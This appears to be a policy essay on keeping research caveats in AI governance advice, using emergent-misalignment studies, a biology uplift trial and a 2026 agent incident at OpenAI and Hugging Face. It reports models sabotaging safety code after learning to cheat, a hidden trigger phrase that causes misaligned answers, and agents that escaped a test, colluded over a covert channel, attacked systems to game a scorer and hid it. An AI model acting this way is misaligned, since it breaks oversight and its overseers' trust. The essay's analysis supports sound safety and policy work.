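Two further results matter for test design. The affected model still refused most openly harmful requests, so an inspector who checked only whether it refused dangerous requests would probably have passed it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which reviews the research, distinguishes the effect from a jailbreak because of these refusals. Betley's team also trained a version to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. About half of that version's answers were misaligned when the phrase was present, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 when it was absent.

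### Replications and explanations

Other researchers produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and a small add-on that adjusts a tiny part of the network was enough to cause it. Betley's team found almost none in GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, but their paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, includes a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

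All these researchers deliberately made their training data bad. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers came closer to normal development by letting a model learn to cheat on some of the company's real programming tasks. The model then misbehaved in other ways, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. The researchers had first given it documents describing the cheats, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen without such documents. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

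Researchers only partly understand why the effect occurs. OpenAI researchers found patterns inside GPT-4o that were associated with villainous characters in its training text and became more active after the bad fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model on a few hundred good examples largely restored its behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after the narrow training by examining its internal activity beforehand. None of the training schedules they tried reduced the wider damage while teaching the narrow task equally well.

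| Question | Answer for emergent misalignment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Narrow harmful training led to bad answers on unrelated subjects | Evidence |
| Systems | Several model families, at rates from almost zero to about half | Evidence |
| Generality | Probably other models too; unknown for ordinary training data | Inference |
| Harm | A company could damage a tested model without noticing | Inference |
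| Action | Test again after further training | Judgement that the tests are worth their cost |
| What would change it | Surveys of ordinary fine-tuned models; a reliable way to predict the damage | Future evidence |

### Three recommendations from one result

An adviser in a hurry might write:

> Research proves that fine-tuning makes AI systems malicious. Governments should ban all further training of released models.

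A ban on fine-tuning would treat an effect of deliberately harmful data as an effect of all fine-tuning, without accounting for the models that barely changed. It would also outlaw the repair that OpenAI's researchers found, because that repair is further training.

A nervous adviser might go to the other extreme:

Some research suggests that further training may sometimes affect some models' behaviour, and policymakers may wish to consider whether this needs more attention.

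Every word of this is defensible, but no developer could ever break it and no official could tell whether anyone had followed it. A better version gives an instruction and says what supports it:

Developers should repeat tests of open-ended behaviour whenever they train a frontier model further, before people start using the changed model. In experiments on several model families, training on a narrow harmful task made some models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Those experiments used deliberately bad data, and nobody knows how often ordinary training has this effect, but the tests are cheap enough to require anyway. Governments should review this advice within a year.

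The sentence about cost contains the value judgement. Someone who disagrees with it can say so without disputing the experiments.

### Turning the advice into a treaty clause

A treaty could express the third version like this:

> (1) A developer that further trains a covered model shall repeat the tests in Annex C before anyone uses the changed model outside a secure test environment. (2) "Further training" means any change to a model's weights since its last complete tests, however little computation it takes, and any lasting change to the model's internal activity. (3) If a result exceeds the reporting level in Annex C, the developer shall, within 14 days, send the Reviewer the results from before and after the change. (4) No developer may present a clean result as proof that a model is aligned. (5) The Parties shall review this article every year. It expires after three years unless they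 renew it. *Annex C.* The tests consist of at least 50 open-ended questions on subjects unrelated to the further training, with 100 answers to each. The developer shall report each question separately. The reporting level is a rise of five percentage points in misaligned answers on any question.

Each caveat from the research has a place in this text.

| Caveat | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Researchers cannot yet say which models are vulnerable | Scope: every covered model |
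| A tiny amount of training can be enough | Definition: no minimum amount of computation |
| Tests of refusal can miss the effect | Annex: open-ended questions |
| The damage is uneven | Annex: separate results for each question |
| A hidden trigger can defeat the tests | Paragraph 4: no claim of proof |
| Nobody knows how often ordinary training does this | Review and expiry dates |

The definition is the easiest part for a drafter to get wrong. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 400 tokens each takes about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, roughly 200,000 times less than MIRI's proposed limit on further training. A clause that started at any such threshold would never apply to this kind of fine-tuning. The definition has a second half because researchers have also produced emergent misalignment by steering, which alters the signals inside a network while it runs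 without changing its weights.

Separate results for each question are necessary because an average can hide a serious fault. If a model gave misaligned answers to one question 60% of the time and never to the other 49, its average rate of misaligned answers would be only 1.2%.

The figures of 50 questions, 100 answers and five points are choices that no experiment determines, which is another reason to keep them in an annex. Like all alignment tests, these would have the weakness that a model may recognise them. The clause would also do little about people who download a model and fine-tune it at home, because inspectors would not know who they were.

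### An inconclusive trial in biology

The experiments on emergent misalignment found a clear effect, but its practical importance is uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied an obviously important danger, but its results were inconclusive.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without instruction on tasks that together represent how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who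 had used AI.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, from a later pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

AI users did slightly worse in the first row, but two more successes in their group would have reversed the order. A company arguing against safeguards could quote that row without saying so. If the internet group's success rate is taken as 6.6%, the interval allows a rate with AI anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

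The trial also did not test the worst case. The models are now more than a year old, the participants were beginners, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A campaigner could just as easily quote the last row to claim that AI makes people 1.4 times as likely to succeed. That estimate comes from a model the researchers fitted after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval includes both no effect and a moderate reduction in success. They put the probability that AI helps on a typical task at 85.5%, but this counts help of any size.

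The other results that favor AI users are also weaker than they look. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, but people had to pass one step to reach the next, so the 21 results are not independent. Among people who attended nearly every session, AI users did significantly better at growing cells, but this was one of several comparisons and it leaves out those who gave up. The trial also excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project.

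The result makes very large effects on beginners less likely for models of that generation. Hong and colleagues say that their upper limit probably excludes an average effect above about 2.6 times. The result does not establish whether there is a risk.

Whether a 1.4-fold effect is acceptable is a value judgement that depends on the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that beginners using only the internet would cause one serious outbreak every ten years. If AI made them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the interval would shrink to about seven years, or to less than four at the upper limit of the estimate. Many people would accept that increase for car theft but not for epidemics.

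A fair recommendation would be to keep existing safeguards on biological questions and repeat the trial with newer models and more people. The new trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the same low starting point. The advice should then change if the new trial gives a clear result in either direction.

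### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

Several investigations describe in detail the incident that has shaped AI diplomacy since July, but it was not an experiment and had no control group. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped from a cybersecurity test and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as a prototype "not intended for release".

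METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the week of 7 to 13 July. A mistake in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found a channel through which they could communicate. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

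These numbers can mislead without their denominators. "Most agents joined the attack" is true of the 1,200 that used the channel, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If the total was 20,000, 3.5% took part, and many of those had been given a task they could not complete honestly.

METR states the limits of its investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, some of the activity was missing from their data, and they had so much text that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, so it cannot show where the tendency to cheat came from. Citing the incident as a case of emergent misalignment would be a mistake.

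Early statements also went out of date. Hugging Face first said, according to Scientific American, that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. By late August, Metz and Stone had reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents had also downloaded source code. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had noticed by 26 May that models were reaching the internet, and that early signals could have led to a faster response.

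### How the UN panel described it

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief drew on the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and other research, so it adds more interpretation than new facts about July. The panel's summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports what the agents did and that no human directed the individual steps. It separately calls the incident a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control, without giving a probability or date. It presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, not as recommendations.

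The brief also makes a claim about causes. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes it as saying that the agents pursued "a goal that developers had not assigned", namely cheating on the test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute rejects that kind of description. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argues that people are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on a task the AI had been directed to do. Her account fits well with the agents' interest in the scorer, but it explains less well why they tried to hide their cheating, unless hiding it was also a way to score.

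The choice of words affects who gets the blame. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that these two terms could help OpenAI's defence in the current investigations by drawing attention away from managers' decisions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw a security problem and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Both accounts can be true, since a company can train a model that cheats and also neglect the isolation that should have contained it.

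The word "malicious" causes similar trouble. OpenAI said that its models had no malicious intent, according to Fortune (2026), while Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026) quotes the UN panel as calling the conduct malicious because the agents had identified the actions as unauthorised, taken them anyway and tried to conceal them. A treaty clause should list this conduct, which is visible in the logs, and leave out the word "malicious", because intent in the human sense is not visible there.

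### From the brief to the headlines

The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI keeps the most important caveat, that the brief does not predict severe loss of control and does not treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. But other parts of the release make stronger claims than the summary does. The summary says that stopping the agents does not demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable ones, while the release says there is no assurance that humans can reliably keep agents under control "today". The release also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a phrase that several news reports repeated.

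Journalists then removed more of the caveats. The release says the brief "suggests" that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* turns this tentative description into an instruction that safety "must no longer" be treated merely as a corporate matter. Cooperativa's first sentence mentions a possible future loss of control, but its headline says that the hack reflects loss of control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* attributes a demand to the panel, which had avoided making one. The mistake is understandable, because the release quotes a panel member saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards".

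Political leaders mostly expressed values, which incident reports can't prove or disprove. In the appeal by Finland and Norway, for example, 22 countries said that AI must remain under human direction and control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the brief and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's later remark about a "dangerous tipping point" was a factual claim. It went further than the panel, which had not estimated how close such a point might be.

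One of the METR investigators kept personal opinion separate from the report's findings. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the investigator called the incident a major warning shot, and perhaps the last, and identified this as a personal view.

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody knows how many agent runs the 44 cases came from, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is. That is enough to justify investigations, which would be useful whether the main cause was bad training or careless security. To justify a worldwide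 halt, a government would also need other evidence, or a judgement that the possible harm is too great to wait for more.

### Research on how caveats disappear

Most of the research on how findings lose their caveats comes from medicine. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the scientific papers behind them and the news stories that followed. Forty per cent of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper had. When a release exaggerated its advice, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but it suggests that journalists are often not the first to exaggerate.

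The problem can start earlier, in the paper's own abstract. In 2012 Amélie Yavchitz and colleagues examined 70 press releases about randomised trials and found that 47% made the treatment look misleadingly good, as did 40% of the conclusions in the papers' abstracts. A release was far more likely to mislead if the abstract did. The biology trial's abstract is much better because it gives the main numbers. But it also says that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, and it doesn't mention how little power the trial had to detect an increase. An official who read only the abstract could easily take this as reassurance.

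Cautious wording may lose authors less attention and trust than they might fear. In a randomised trial of press releases, published in 2019, Rachel Adams and colleagues found no sign that more careful wording reduced news coverage. A year later, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported that giving a numerical range lowered readers' trust in a figure only slightly, while a vague verbal warning lowered it more.

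Officials increasingly use software to summarise research, which adds another step at which caveats can be lost. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly, for example by turning a result about the patients in a study into a claim about patients in general. Asking the models to be accurate made this worse. Newer models may do better, but a ministry would have to test them to find out. Researchers have done much less work on what happens to caveats in the final step, when recommendations become legislation.

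### A checklist for writers of recommendations

- Name the systems and the date in the same sentence as the finding.
- Give every rate with its denominator, and every estimate with its range.
- Say whether the researchers chose the analysis before or after they saw the data.
- State the harm, and say which links between the finding and the harm are assumptions.
- Mark the value judgement, including who would pay for the action and who would bear the risk of waiting.
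- Write an instruction that somebody could break.
- Say what result would make you withdraw it, and set a date to look.
- Write the headline yourself, then check it, the press release and any translation against the paper.
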